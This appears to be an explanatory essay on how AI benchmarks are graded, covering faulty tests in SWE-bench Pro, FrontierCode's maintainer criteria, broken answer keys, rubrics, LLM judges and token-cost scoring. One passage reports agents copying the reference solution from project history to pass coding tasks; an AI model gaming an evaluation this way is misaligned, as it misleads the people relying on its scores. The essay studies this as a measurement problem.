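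The 24% fits VentureBeat's account only as a share of all trials, not of correct solutions. VentureBeat also gives an overall error rate of 32%, which is about the sum of the 24% for correct patches wrongly failed and the 8.5% for incorrect patches wrongly passed. If the two figures were shares of correct and incorrect patches respectively, the overall rate would have to lie between them.

The error rates are then higher when measured, as is usual, as shares of the correct patches and of the wrong patches. If the tests had passed 50 of every 100 trials, 8.5 of those 50 would have had wrong patches and 41.5 correct ones. With the 24 correct patches that failed, there would have been 65.5 correct patches in total. The tests would have rejected 37% of the correct patches (24 of 65.5) and accepted 25% of the wrong ones (8.5 of 34.5). Whatever the actual pass rate, the two errors together would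 make the benchmark understate the models' success by 15.5 percentage points on average.

The small sample is another weakness. The plan implies 900 trials per benchmark, but the technology blog Noqta (2026) reports that Datacurve's judge reviewed 789 for SWE-bench Pro and 735 for DeepSWE. The 789 SWE-bench Pro trials cover only 30 tasks, and one badly written test could affect 30 trials, nearly 4% of the total. The audit is therefore weaker evidence about the benchmark as a whole than 789 independent trials would be.

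Datacurve also had an interest in the outcome. The same judge found that DeepSWE's own tests rejected correct solutions in 1.1% of trials and accepted wrong ones in 0.3%. No human checked these verdicts, although Datacurve published the tasks, the agents' records and the test software so that others could. *Auditing DeepSWE*, an outside check, reports a reference solution that failed its own test.

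Even so, OpenAI's later audit supports the general finding that SWE-bench Pro has many faulty tests, and at least one of Datacurve's examples doesn't depend on the judge's opinion. In that example, the original developer had moved some logic into a private helper function, which the hidden tests imported. An agent that wrote the same logic directly where the program needed it failed, as in pylint-4551.

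The audit also found undeserved passes by agents that looked up the reference solution, which was in the full project history SWE-bench Pro gave them. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did this in more than 12% of the reviewed trials, and those trials accounted for about 25% and 18% of their passes, respectively. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did. A test suite can't detect this, because a copied solution works as well as an original one. Evaluators can prevent it by deleting all project history after the date of the issue, as Epoch AI does in its SWE-bench Verified runs.

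### Tests that allow other solutions

The simplest fix is to tell the agent what the tests require. SWE-bench Pro does this by adding a list of requirements to each task. Epoch AI tells models not to modify the tests, because a model might otherwise make a sensible change, such as renaming a method, that the original tests would reject.

Such instructions have side effects. Agents on SWE-bench Pro also receive an instruction not to modify any tests. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 wrote and ran new tests in over 80% of their trials on DeepSWE, but in only 28% and 18% of those on SWE-bench Pro. The instruction may have discouraged them from writing new tests, which is a useful habit. Detailed requirements also leave the agent fewer design decisions, so the benchmark no longer measures whether it can make the missing ones well.

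Another approach is to test only what a user of the program could observe, which is how Epoch AI describes DeepSWE's tests. DeepSWE has 113 tasks from 91 projects, with handwritten tests instead of tests taken from past pull requests. For pylint-4551, a behavioral test would run pyreverse on a small example and inspect the diagram, regardless of the names of pyreverse's internal functions.

Someone would still have to decide which diagrams are acceptable. The user asked for "something like" *a : String*, but Python's name for the type is *str*. A behavioral test that looked for the exact word "String" would still be too narrow.

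Mathematical functions are easier to test. For the SymPy task, a program could try every x from 0 to 16 and compare the ones that work with the function's output, without needing a reference patch. Gorinova and colleagues recommend tests like this, which check for a property that every correct solution must have. They also suggest comparing a patch's behavior with several alternative implementations instead of one. When a benchmark keeps a single reference patch, they want its designers to state which of the patch's behaviors are required and which are incidental. They consider it an open problem to specify what software should do without also prescribing how. Properties that every correct solution must have are also hard to find for a vague request to tidy up a design.

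Benchmark authors can also try their tests on different solutions before publishing them. For FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI company Cognition, Lu and colleagues had each task's author write a valid solution that differed from the reference. If it failed, the grading was too rigid. The author also had to act as a lazy or dishonest programmer and try to get a wrong solution accepted. These checks work well when the author can anticipate the alternatives models will choose, which is easier for a small fix than for a large feature.

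Where names and error messages may vary, FrontierCode has a language model adapt the tests to each submission before running them. In pylint-4551, the model could replace get_annotation with the name the agent chose. This directly addresses the problem of narrow tests, but the model must change only incidental details. If it changed an expected result to match a faulty program, the tests would pass that program, producing a false positive.

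Language models can also write extra tests to catch wrong solutions, but those tests need checking too. In one trial on 11 broken tasks, 65 of 105 decisive new tests failed on the reference solution. Running every new test against a known correct solution catches such mistakes with little effort, but it can't show whether the test would accept a different correct solution.

### Grading on whether a maintainer would merge

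FrontierCode is meant to test whether a maintainer would merge a patch, which is the question METR asked its maintainers. More than 20 open-source developers built the tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. A patch scores zero if it fails any blocking criterion, meaning a requirement the maintainer would refuse to merge it without. Otherwise, its score depends on a weighted list of criteria that also covers style and readability.

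Some of these checks are ordinary tests. Others limit which files the agent may change, or run the agent's own tests on the old code to confirm that they fail there. A language model grades qualities that a program can't easily measure.

This standard deliberately rejects some working code. One task asks for a function, LOG_WARNING, that prints warnings to the error output with the prefix "warning:". The agent must then use it for every warning in the program. For messages of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used LOG_WARNING for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error output. The screen shows the same text as in the approved version. But if somebody later redirected LOG_WARNING to a file, only the first line of each message would go there. The maintainer made this a blocking criterion, so the patch scored zero.

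Whether that is a false negative depends on what the score is for. A user who needs the program to run today has lost nothing, but a maintainer who has to look after it for years has good reason to object. The request to use the function for every warning arguably covers the later lines too. But a blocking criterion turns one maintainer's judgment into a fixed rule, and METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged.

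Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, released in October 2026, has 43% more blocking criteria than its predecessor and larger tasks from a wider range of projects. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the one the project originally adopted, often because reviewers found that the original mishandled unusual cases.

The new version also emphasizes thoroughness, or requirements that the prompt doesn't state but that a good programmer should infer. For instance, if an issue reports a bug in one part of the code and a sibling part has the same bug, the agent should fix both. This resembles the wide tests that OpenAI criticized, but an agent can find the sibling bug by reading the code, while nothing in the SymPy issue indicates that the function should also handle divisors that aren't prime. OpenAI applied the same standard in July, when it counted an unstated requirement as a fault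 only if an agent couldn't reasonably infer it. Careful reviewers could disagree about whether a particular task's requirements meet that standard.

Cognition's scores show each model at its best reasoning effort:

| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
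| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. This score is not the share of patches that a maintainer would merge, because a patch that clears every blocking criterion can still lose points for style. The share that passes is therefore at least as high as the score and probably higher.

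The gap between the first and last models in the table grew from about 10 points to 28. Cognition presents this as separating the models' abilities more clearly. But larger tasks and stricter criteria would also widen the gap, even if some criteria were unfair, so the wider gap alone doesn't show that the grading is accurate.

A count of grading errors would be better evidence, and Lu and colleagues report an 81% reduction for the first version. They describe this in one place as 81% fewer false positives than SWE-bench Pro, and in another as 81% fewer misclassifications of both kinds than other leading benchmarks. The figure comes from their own analysis of agents' records. Cognition said at launch that it had no plans to publish the tasks, since models might then train on them. Withholding them protects the benchmark from the memorization that spoiled SWE-bench Verified, but it also prevents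 outsiders from auditing the tasks as they did with SWE-bench Pro. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels that version "Not enough info".

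## Scoring tasks with several right answers or none fixed in advance

Graders of code can run the program, but in many other tasks they have only a written answer or a document. How hard it is to grade depends on how many good answers exist. Some questions have one answer that people write in different ways, such as "4" and "$4.00". Others have several correct answers, such as a request for a prime number between 10 and 20. A request for a business plan has no correct answer, so a grader can only judge whether one plan is better or worse than another.

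### One answer in different forms

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, searched nine widely used benchmarks for faulty questions. In one word problem from GSM8K, a boy buys 20 popsicles at $0.25 each and 4 ice cream bars at $0.50 each. The grader accepted "$7" as the total but rejected "$7.00". When people reviewed the first 100 GSM8K questions, they found about 30 with faults, and 28 of those faults were in the grading rather than in the question or the answer key.

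In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) audited nine benchmarks that require models to apply written rules and found a more damaging case. In one set of tax questions, the scoring program deleted decimal points, so it read a model's answer of $259,487.13 as 25,948,713 and failed it. The program also rejected a correct answer of zero. After Xiao and Cai fixed both faults and rescored the same responses from three models, the number of accepted answers per model rose from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91.

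Experts can't check every answer to thousands of questions, so Truong and colleagues used data on which models answered each question correctly to choose which questions experts should review. If a benchmark's average score measures a single ability, models that get one question right should be more likely to get the others right. The method flags questions that break this pattern because weak models get them right and strong models get them wrong. Experts then reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks. The highest number of faulty questions found in any one benchmark was 42 of the 50 (84%).

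The method can flag a sound question that tests a different skill. It also can't detect a fault that makes every model fail, because the models' results then don't differ. Truong and colleagues recommend using results from 60 to 80 models made by at least ten organizations.

They also had OpenAI's o1 review the first 100 GSM8K questions and reported that its flags were 98% precise. That figure is hard to reconcile with about 30 faulty questions, since a single false alarm would lower the precision to about 97%. It may instead be the share of all 100 questions that o1 classified correctly.

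A few faulty questions can greatly change how models rank when most score close to 100%. After an earlier team revised GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place.

### Answer keys that break their own rules

Better matching doesn't help if the reference answer is wrong. RuleArena Tax, one of the benchmarks that Xiao and Cai audited, gives the model tax forms and a taxpayer's figures. One line of the form is for tax minus credits, or zero if the result is negative. In one case, the tax is $7,102 and the credits are $8,192, so the difference is −$1,090 and the correct entry is zero. The program that produced the answer key didn't replace the negative result with zero and carried −$1,090 forward. Another $703 due is then added, so the key gives a refund of $387, while a model that follows the form finds that the taxpayer owes $703.

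The same omission changed 27 of the 300 reference answers. Correcting them raised the scores of all three models. Claude Haiku 5.5 gained 15 accepted answers and Gemma 4 31B gained 25, which reduced Haiku's lead over Gemma from 14 answers to 4.

Some errors don't show up in the reference answer. In another tax benchmark, a reference program counts a dependent father twice and leaves out the taxpayer's own exemption. Each exemption is worth $2,000, so the two errors cancel, like the sign errors in the quadratic, and the total is still the correct $4,000.

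An answer key can also contradict the question or itself. ConditionalQA has a question about who, *other than* a colleague and a trade union representative, may accompany a worker to a meeting, but the key lists both among the answers. In PolicyGuardBench, where the task is to judge whether an agent broke a rule, identical inputs sometimes have opposite labels. A model that always gives the same answer to the same input will be marked wrong on at least 61 of the 11,545 questions in the benchmark's revised test set.

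These examples don't show how common faulty answer keys are, because Xiao and Cai picked the benchmarks and many of the cases by hand. Language models helped with the review, and no experts in tax or law checked the conclusions.

### Questions with several defensible answers

In a third RuleArena task, the model calculates what an airline passenger must pay. The passenger's status gives some bags a higher weight allowance, but the instructions don't say which bags should get it. The trip costs $1,019 if the allowance goes to bags 2 and 3, but $949 if it goes to bags 2 and 5, because bag 5 weighs 69 pounds and then avoids a surcharge. The answer key has $949, which a passenger would prefer, but a model that answers $1,019 may have applied every stated rule correctly.

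SOP-Bench has a similar problem with discretion. In its traffic-fraud cases, the policy recommends suspending a medium-risk account but lets the investigator issue a warning instead. The answer key records a suspension in 50 medium-risk cases and a warning in 39. A model that always followed the recommendation would therefore fail 39 of the 200 traffic-fraud cases.

A benchmark's designers can accept every answer that the policy permits, or they can add an instruction that leaves only one. Telling the model to find the cheapest baggage arrangement would make $949 the only correct answer, but it would also change the task, so the designers would need new responses from every model. Accepting several answers leaves the task unchanged, but it requires someone to list them or write a program that recognizes them, which nobody can do for a medical consultation or a marketing plan.

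### Weighted rubrics

OpenAI's HealthBench scores replies to 5,000 health conversations against rubrics written by physicians. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, explain the calculation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. The grader adds up the points for every criterion the reply meets, divides by the sum of the positive points, and raises any negative result to zero.

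One of their examples concerns a patient with hemophilia whose joint is still bleeding after treatment and whose blood pressure is falling. The table shows the real reply and an invented one that also tells the user to get emergency help:

| Criterion | Points | Real reply | Invented reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | 0 | +10 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | −10 | 0 |
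| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | +7 | +7 |
| Recommends a specific dose of clotting factor | +8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total, out of 25 | | −3 | 17 |
| Score | | 0 | 0.68 |

The advice to call for help is worth 20 points here, since a reply that omits it misses out on 10 points and has another 10 deducted. The zero floor also hides differences between bad replies, because totals of −10 and −3 would both score zero.

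A rubric gives no credit for a good idea that its writers did not foresee. For example, bleeding that continues after treatment can mean that the patient has developed antibodies against the clotting factor, but a reply that raised this possibility would get no credit for it under these four criteria.

The weights are another weak point. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) shows that if all criteria count equally, several minor ones can outweigh an essential one. Expert weights are meant to prevent this, but *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench gives no clear reason for ranking one element above another. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined 48 expert-written rubrics from two other benchmarks. In 10 of them, more of the score depended on requirements that an expert panel considered less essential.

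Rubrics can also reward padding. It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way it could go wrong, so an extra sentence is more likely to gain points than to lose them. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) therefore raises the penalties for unwanted content until they at least match what a reply could gain by adding more. HealthBench Professional, a newer set of 525 cases based on clinicians' queries, simply adjusts the score for the length of the response, according to *InclusionMed* (2026).

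Some evidence suggests that rubric criteria are mostly sound. *Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) compared the 985 clinical criteria in HealthBench Professional with medical guidelines and found that the guidelines supported 881 (89%) and contradicted 28. Rubrics also seem to make automatic grading more accurate. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), an LLM judge's scores correlated with physicians' scores at 0.54 when the judge used a rubric for each case and at 0.26 when it had none.

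### Blind comparison with human work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) grades models by expert comparison instead of criteria listed in advance. It asked professionals from 44 occupations to turn their own work into tasks, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a slide deck. A task takes an expert seven hours on average. Another expert in the same occupation compares the model's work with a professional's, without being told which is which, and chooses the better one or declares a tie.

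For each model, the researchers collected nine comparisons per task, with three graders judging each of three attempts. Suppose a model wins three, ties two and loses four. If ties count in the model's favor, its score is 5/9, or 56%. If each tie counts as half a win, its score is 4/9, or 44%. GDPval's best-known figures count wins and ties together, so a model that always tied with the professional would score 100%. In October 2025, the highest score was 47.6%, for Claude Opus 4.1.

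Graders who compare answers directly can credit an idea that no rubric's author thought of, but the result depends on their taste. Claude Opus 4.1 was strongest on layout and formatting and GPT-5 on accuracy, so a grader who cares about appearance might prefer Claude's slides, while one who checks the calculations might prefer GPT-5's. Blinding is also imperfect, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

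Patwardhan and colleagues treat this subjectivity as part of the test, since employers and clients also judge work by its presentation. Some formatting faults are hard to call matters of taste. More than half of GPT-5's PDF files contained stray black squares. Prompting the model to carefully check its work and formatting removed the squares and raised its win rate by 5 points. That improvement mattered to users, but it is weak evidence that the model had become better at accounting or law.

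A comparison also doesn't show how good either piece of work is. A model can win because the professional's version was poor, or lose narrowly with work a client would happily accept. Each comparison takes an expert more than an hour, which makes the method slow too.

### A scale from a simple baseline to an expert solution

Some tasks have no known best answer, but a grader can still score how good each answer is. *FrontierCS* (Mang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collects 156 computer science problems of this kind. In one, the model writes a program that packs irregular blocks into the smallest possible grid. The grader runs the program, checks that no blocks overlap and calculates how much of the grid they fill. A human expert filled 87% and GPT-5 filled 47%.

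FrontierCS scores the algorithmic problems relative to a trivial baseline and a strong human solution. The exact formula varies between problems, but linear scaling illustrates the idea. Suppose a trivial program that fills 30% of the grid earns 0 points and the expert's 87% earns 100. GPT-5's 47% would then earn (47 − 30) / (87 − 30), or about 30 points. If the trivial program filled 40%, the same packing would earn only about 15. The scores therefore depend heavily on the baseline, even though the measurement is exact.

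Scoring solutions by a measured objective gives credit for partial progress, needs no LLM judge, and accepts any algorithm that stays within the time and memory limits. But it only works when a program can measure the objective. Packing density is a good measure of a packing program, but nobody has a comparable number for a legal argument. Even in computer science, a database may have to be accurate, fast and cheap, so someone must decide how much accuracy to give up for speed.

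Mang and colleagues concluded from FrontierCS that the best models of late 2025 were far behind human experts, but that gap was partly built into the benchmark. Reviewers accepted an algorithmic problem only after confirming that the human solution was much better than the best model's. FrontierCS can show how models improve on these problems over time, but it doesn't give an unbiased estimate of how models compared with experts at the start.

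### What happens when an LLM judge gets a false solution

Rubrics and comparisons both need a judge, and benchmarks increasingly use a language model. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) compared five such judges (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1) with human markers.

The researchers measured how large the marking errors were and whether the judges ranked work in the same order as people did. A judge can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If three essays deserve 50, 60 and 70, a judge that gives them 70, 60 and 50 has the right average but the wrong order.

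The clearest test used 1,151 school and textbook questions, most of them worth one or two marks. The five judges marked each answer once without a solution, once with the official solution and once with a deliberately false one, which might have the wrong sign or a number ten times too large. The table shows the results for the judges' average marks. A rank agreement of 1 means that these marks put the answers in the same order as the human markers did, and 0 means that the two orders were unrelated.

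| Solution supplied | Average error, as a share of the available marks | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7% | 0.849 |
| Official | 8.3% | 0.885 |
| False | 31.6% | 0.772 |

When given the false solution, the judges marked down correct work. On the 652 answers that human markers had given full marks, individual judges took off an average of between 29% and 60% of the marks, compared with about 4% to 12% under the other two conditions. On five questions worth several marks, all five judges gave zero to a fully correct answer.

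The judges still tended to rank good answers above bad ones, so the false solutions distorted the ranking less than the marks. The study had only one answer to each question, so it could not test whether a false solution would change the ranking of several models on the same question. The answers also came from GPT-3.5 instead of students. The prompt told the judges to compare each answer with the supplied solution and mark strictly, so their reliance on false solutions partly reflects their instructions.

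Giving the judges correct solutions also caused some errors. Without a solution, all five judges gave full marks to 13 answers that people had given zero. With the official solution, this fell to 2, but the number of fully correct answers that all five gave zero rose from 9 to 12. In one such case, the judges rejected 9.361 yards because the textbook had rounded it to 9.4. A language model can therefore fail to match equivalent answers, just like the simple programs that rejected "$7.00".

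Lin (2026) makes the case for LLM judges in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*. Six inexpensive configurations of two models marked answers to 24 questions from Taiwanese exams. On half of these questions, agreement was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with only the official answer, on a scale where 1 means the judges are interchangeable. Agreement fell to 0.628 without the official answer. More expensive judges gave nearly the same marks as the cheap ones.

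Lin had no human markers, so the study shows that the judges agreed with one another, not that their marks were right. Together with the physics results, it suggests that the reliability of LLM judges depends largely on the official answer. If that answer is wrong, several judges may agree on the same wrong mark, so using more judges wouldn't protect a benchmark from the faulty answer keys that Xiao and Cai found.

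### Essays and other open-ended work

The physics judges did much worse on essays. Yeadon and colleagues used 55 scripts, each with five short essays on topics such as the interpretation of quantum mechanics. Without guidance, the judges gave an average mark of 52, compared with 66 from human markers. When the researchers added marked example essays, the average rose to 64. The average error of the combined judges fell from 13.4 marks to 3.2, less than the typical difference of 6.8 between two human markers.

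The rank agreement with people was practically zero (0.034), despite the apparent success. The examples had helped the judges match the usual range of marks, but not tell good essays from bad ones.

The human markers hardly agreed on the order either, with an average rank agreement of 0.054. By a standard formula from test theory, even a perfect judge of these essays would have a correlation of only about 0.4 with the average of five such markers. These marks were therefore a poor standard for testing any judge, and the study can't establish that language models are bad at judging essays.

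Essay marking is sometimes more reliable than this. *The black box of AI assessment*, by Christodoulou and Wheadon, describes a system in which judges choose the better of two pieces of children's writing. Two people agree about 85% of the time, and the AI judges agree with people 82 to 83% of the time. Christodoulou and Wheadon, who work for the company that sells the system, report that most large disagreements came from human mistakes, such as pressing the wrong button or being misled by bad handwriting. The children ranged widely in age and skill, which makes many comparisons easier than ranking university essays of similar quality.

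### How closely judges agree with people

Defenders of LLM judges argue that it is fair to compare a judge's agreement with people to how often people agree with one another. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, note that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed among themselves. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that, when rubrics were used to rank the same clinical notes, those written by a language model agreed with a clinician's rubric at least as well as two clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other. For GDPval, *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) compared a newer judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with experts.

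| Work and source | Measure | People with people | AI with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional work (Patwardhan and colleagues) | Same preference | 71% | 66% |
| Professional work (*Joules-to-GDP*) | Same verdict | Not reported | 72% |
| Children's writing (Christodoulou and Wheadon) | Same preference | 85% | 82–83% |
| HealthBench replies (Borgohain and Mariathas) | Agreement on criteria | 55–75% | 55–75% |
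| Medical cases (*LiveMedBench*) | Agreement on criteria, where 1 is perfect | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Clinical notes (*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*) | Rank agreement | 0.38–0.43 | 0.42–0.46 |
| Physics essays (Yeadon and colleagues) | Rank agreement, no guidance | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The rows use different measures, so they can't show which kind of work is easiest to judge. Some of the samples are also small. The 72% for professional work is 23 of 32 comparisons, which is compatible with a true rate from about 55% to 84%.

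Raw percentages can overstate agreement between graders because some of it happens by chance. Physicians judged that HealthBench replies met a criterion 77% of the time, and they were unanimous in 77.5% of cases. Two people who each said yes at random 77% of the time would agree in about 65% of cases. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) corrects for chance. Its physicians agreed on 84.1% of verdicts, but their corrected score was 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

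Better questions could reduce some of the disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous wording in a question more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree about a HealthBench reply. Genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. Vague criteria may also cause disagreement, though their effect in HealthBench was small. *ExecRubrics* (2026) gives the example "does not overstate certainty", which leaves each grader to decide how much certainty is too much. Most of the disagreement in HealthBench remained unexplained.

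Evaluators can also send doubtful cases to people. In the physics study, the school and textbook answers on which the five judges disagreed most usually had the largest marking errors. Having people mark the 20% with the widest disagreement would remove 59% of the total error. For essays, choosing scripts by disagreement worked worse than choosing them at random.

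## Experiments that limit thinking or charge for it

Most graders ignore how long a model thinks, but users pay for that thinking and have to wait for it. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) found that hidden reasoning made up a median of 94.7% of the cost of running thinking models on seven benchmarks. Some researchers therefore cap the number of tokens a model can use or deduct marks for the tokens it uses. The scores depend heavily on which rule they choose.

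### Two models under five rules

Suppose model A answers 90% of questions correctly and writes 20,000 tokens per question, while model B answers 80% correctly with 4,000 tokens.

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 80% | A |
| Accuracy per 1,000 tokens | 4.5 points | 20 points | B |
| Accuracy squared, divided by tokens | 0.41 | 1.60 | B |
| OckScore | 79.0 | 76.6 | A |
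| Marginal gain over B | 2.0 | (baseline) | A |

Zhu and Li (2025), in *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, describe the third rule, which squares accuracy to stop models from gaining too much by being brief. Squaring isn't enough here, because A uses five times as many tokens as B and would need an accuracy of 179% to match B under this rule.

The OckScore comes from Du, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *OckBench*. It subtracts a penalty that grows more slowly as replies get longer:

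OckScore = accuracy − 10 × ln(1 + tokens / 10,000)

The marginal gain is the Token Economy Score of Wani and colleagues, which divides the accuracy gained, in percentage points, by the ratio of the two token counts. The score for A is 2, because it gains 10 points with five times the tokens. Wani and colleagues treat any score above 1 as efficient, but call that threshold a convention.

Rules that divide by tokens also reward guessing. On a test with four options, a model that guessed at random in 10 tokens would score 25%. That gives it 2,500 points per 1,000 tokens and 62.5 for accuracy squared over tokens, both far above the results for A and B. The marginal gain has a related weakness, because with the guesser as the baseline, A gains 65 points for 2,000 times the tokens and scores only 0.03, although almost any user would prefer A to the guesser.

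Another rule makes a model's score depend on which other models are in the comparison. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) define an Overthinking Score, where higher is better, as the harmonic mean of accuracy and token efficiency. Efficiency runs from 0 for the model with the longest average reply to 1 for the model with the shortest. If the comparison includes only A and B, A scores 0 and B scores 0.89. Adding a third model that writes 200,000 tokens raises A's score to 0.91, above B's, even though A has not changed. When Srivastava and colleagues removed the models with the longest and shortest replies from their own comparison, one at a time, the ranking stayed much the same.

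### What a hard cap measures

A hard cap stops the model after a fixed number of tokens. Suppose every reply from model A is 20,000 tokens long and ends with the answer. If A scores 90% with a cap of 20,000 tokens, it scores zero with a cap of 19,000. Real replies vary in length, so the score usually falls more gradually as the cap is lowered.

A model may already have found the answer when it reaches the cap. Zhu and Li describe a measure called outcome efficiency, the share of a reply's tokens used by the time the model first reaches the correct answer. If model A reaches it after 5,000 tokens and uses another 15,000 to check it, its outcome efficiency is 25%. Under a cap of 10,000 tokens, it would get no marks for a problem it had solved. Softer rules reduce the credit for a correct answer the further the reply exceeds the limit.

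Srivastava and colleagues tested 53 models on 14 basic tasks, such as sorting a list or finding its average. They then reran nine open-weight thinking models with a limit of 1,024 tokens. The paper's introduction describes a fall from 72% to 44%, but this combines the starting score of one model with the final score of another. Results for five of the nine show that some fell much further:

| Model | Accuracy, no cap | Accuracy, capped | Followed instructions, no cap | Followed instructions, capped |
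|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 72.2% | 53.5% | 96.2% | 90.2% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 69.5% | 44.3% | 88.9% | 78.9% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 70.2% | 40.5% | 89.6% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 86.5% | 35.2% | 99.3% | 49.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.1% | 30.2% | 93.1% | 44.6% |

The model was instructed to put its final answer in a box. For the Qwen models, the share of replies that followed this instruction roughly halved, which suggests that many replies ended before the model stated an answer. The capped score therefore reflects where in the reply the model puts its answer, as well as whether it can do arithmetic.

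Srivastava and colleagues conclude that these models can't adapt their thinking to the budget. But a model can plan for a limit only if it knows about it. When the prompt instead requested the answer in as few tokens as possible, the thinking models wrote 38 to 63% fewer tokens and lost 1.4 to 3.9 points, much less than they lost under the cap. The two tests aren't fully comparable, because even the shortened replies from Phi-4-reasoning were about twice as long as the cap allowed.

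The study does find wasted effort. The ordinary model Phi-4 got 78.9% right with 379 tokens per question, while Phi-4-reasoning used 16 times as many and got 72.2%. In one division problem, Phi-4-reasoning found the correct answer and then checked it in three ways. But the smaller Phi-4-mini improved from 54.6% to 70.2% with reasoning training, so the training doesn't always lower accuracy on easy questions.

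### Finding the answer in the trace

Evaluators who limit a model's tokens must decide how to handle unfinished replies, and even finished replies may not state the answer in the expected form. In *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied five rules for extracting answers to replies from five thinking models, which took the multiple-choice test MMLU with a limit of 4,096 tokens. One rule looks for phrases such as "Answer: C", while another takes the last single capital letter in the reply.

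The choice of rule changed the ranking. Under the strictest phrase match, Qwen3-8B came first, ahead of the 32B and 14B versions. A looser version of the same rule put the 14B model first and the 8B model third. In one reply, the last-letter rule selected the "C" from a unit of measurement. A fourth rule required an extra instruction in the prompt, so it also changed what the models wrote.

Jo and colleagues propose giving the question and the trace back to the model, with thinking turned off, and asking it to complete the line "Answer:". This raised scores by 1.2 to 5.0 points over the best rule for each model. It also ranked Qwen3-32B first, at 87.1%, whereas the best rules had ranked it behind the 14B model. In 300 cases where the two methods disagreed, people who read the traces agreed with the new method much more often than with the rules.

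The extra step can add or change an answer, though. Between 2.8% and 6.8% of the replies ended in the middle of the reasoning. If such a trace contains no answer, the model has to produce one, and the mark is then for a new attempt. Jo and colleagues acknowledge that the regenerated answer sometimes differs from one the trace states explicitly.

Extraction may also explain a strange result in the arithmetic study. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.2% in the main comparison, where 63.5% of its replies followed the instructions. In a separate test of thinking budgets, it scored 92 to 93%, and about 95% of its replies followed the instructions.

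### Charging for tokens

OckBench deducts points for long replies instead of capping all replies at the same length. It has 200 problems in mathematics, programming and science. Du and colleagues kept problems that some but not all models could solve, then chose those on which the models' token counts varied most. This selection makes differences in length easy to detect, but it also exaggerates how large they are on ordinary questions.

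Some of the differences in token use are large. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 84.5% of the 200 problems correctly with an average of 28,582 tokens, and Opus 4.7 answered 83.0% with 7,481. Opus 4.7 therefore solved three fewer problems but used almost three-quarters fewer tokens. Its OckScore is 77.4, against 71.0 for Opus 4.6.

Token counts are a poor guide to cost when models charge different prices per token. DeepSeek V4 Flash at maximum effort got 82.5% right with 83,585 tokens per problem, 26 times as many as GPT-5.4 at medium effort, which got 82.0%. DeepSeek's OckScore is 19 points lower, but its output for the whole test cost $4.70 at listed prices, compared with $9.50 for GPT-5.4. A user who cares about money would prefer DeepSeek, though its longer output might put off someone who is waiting for the reply.

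Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, also differ between models. Du and colleagues ran several on the same text and got counts within 10% of one another. At 20,000 tokens, a 10% difference changes the OckScore by about 0.6 points, which matters only when two models are nearly tied.

The weight of the penalty is harder to defend. Du and colleagues chose 10 partly because it ranks models as they expected, with newer and larger ones above older and smaller ones in the same family, but weights of about 2 to 6 fit those expectations best. A curve fitted to the most accurate models at each length gives a weight of about 20. Rankings change little between 5 and 15, but the order at the very top does change. GPT-5.5 at medium effort narrowly beats the same model at extra-high effort with a weight of 10 and loses to it below about 8.7.

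Wani and colleagues ask more narrowly whether turning on thinking is worthwhile for a particular kind of task. They used 151 results, mostly from Artificial Analysis. Thinking was worthwhile on average in competition mathematics, programming and following detailed instructions. It did poorly on MMLU-Pro, which relies heavily on recall, and on the science test GPQA Diamond. Wani and colleagues suggest that a model can't reason its way to a fact it doesn't know. Strong baselines also contribute, because a model that already scores highly has few points left to gain.

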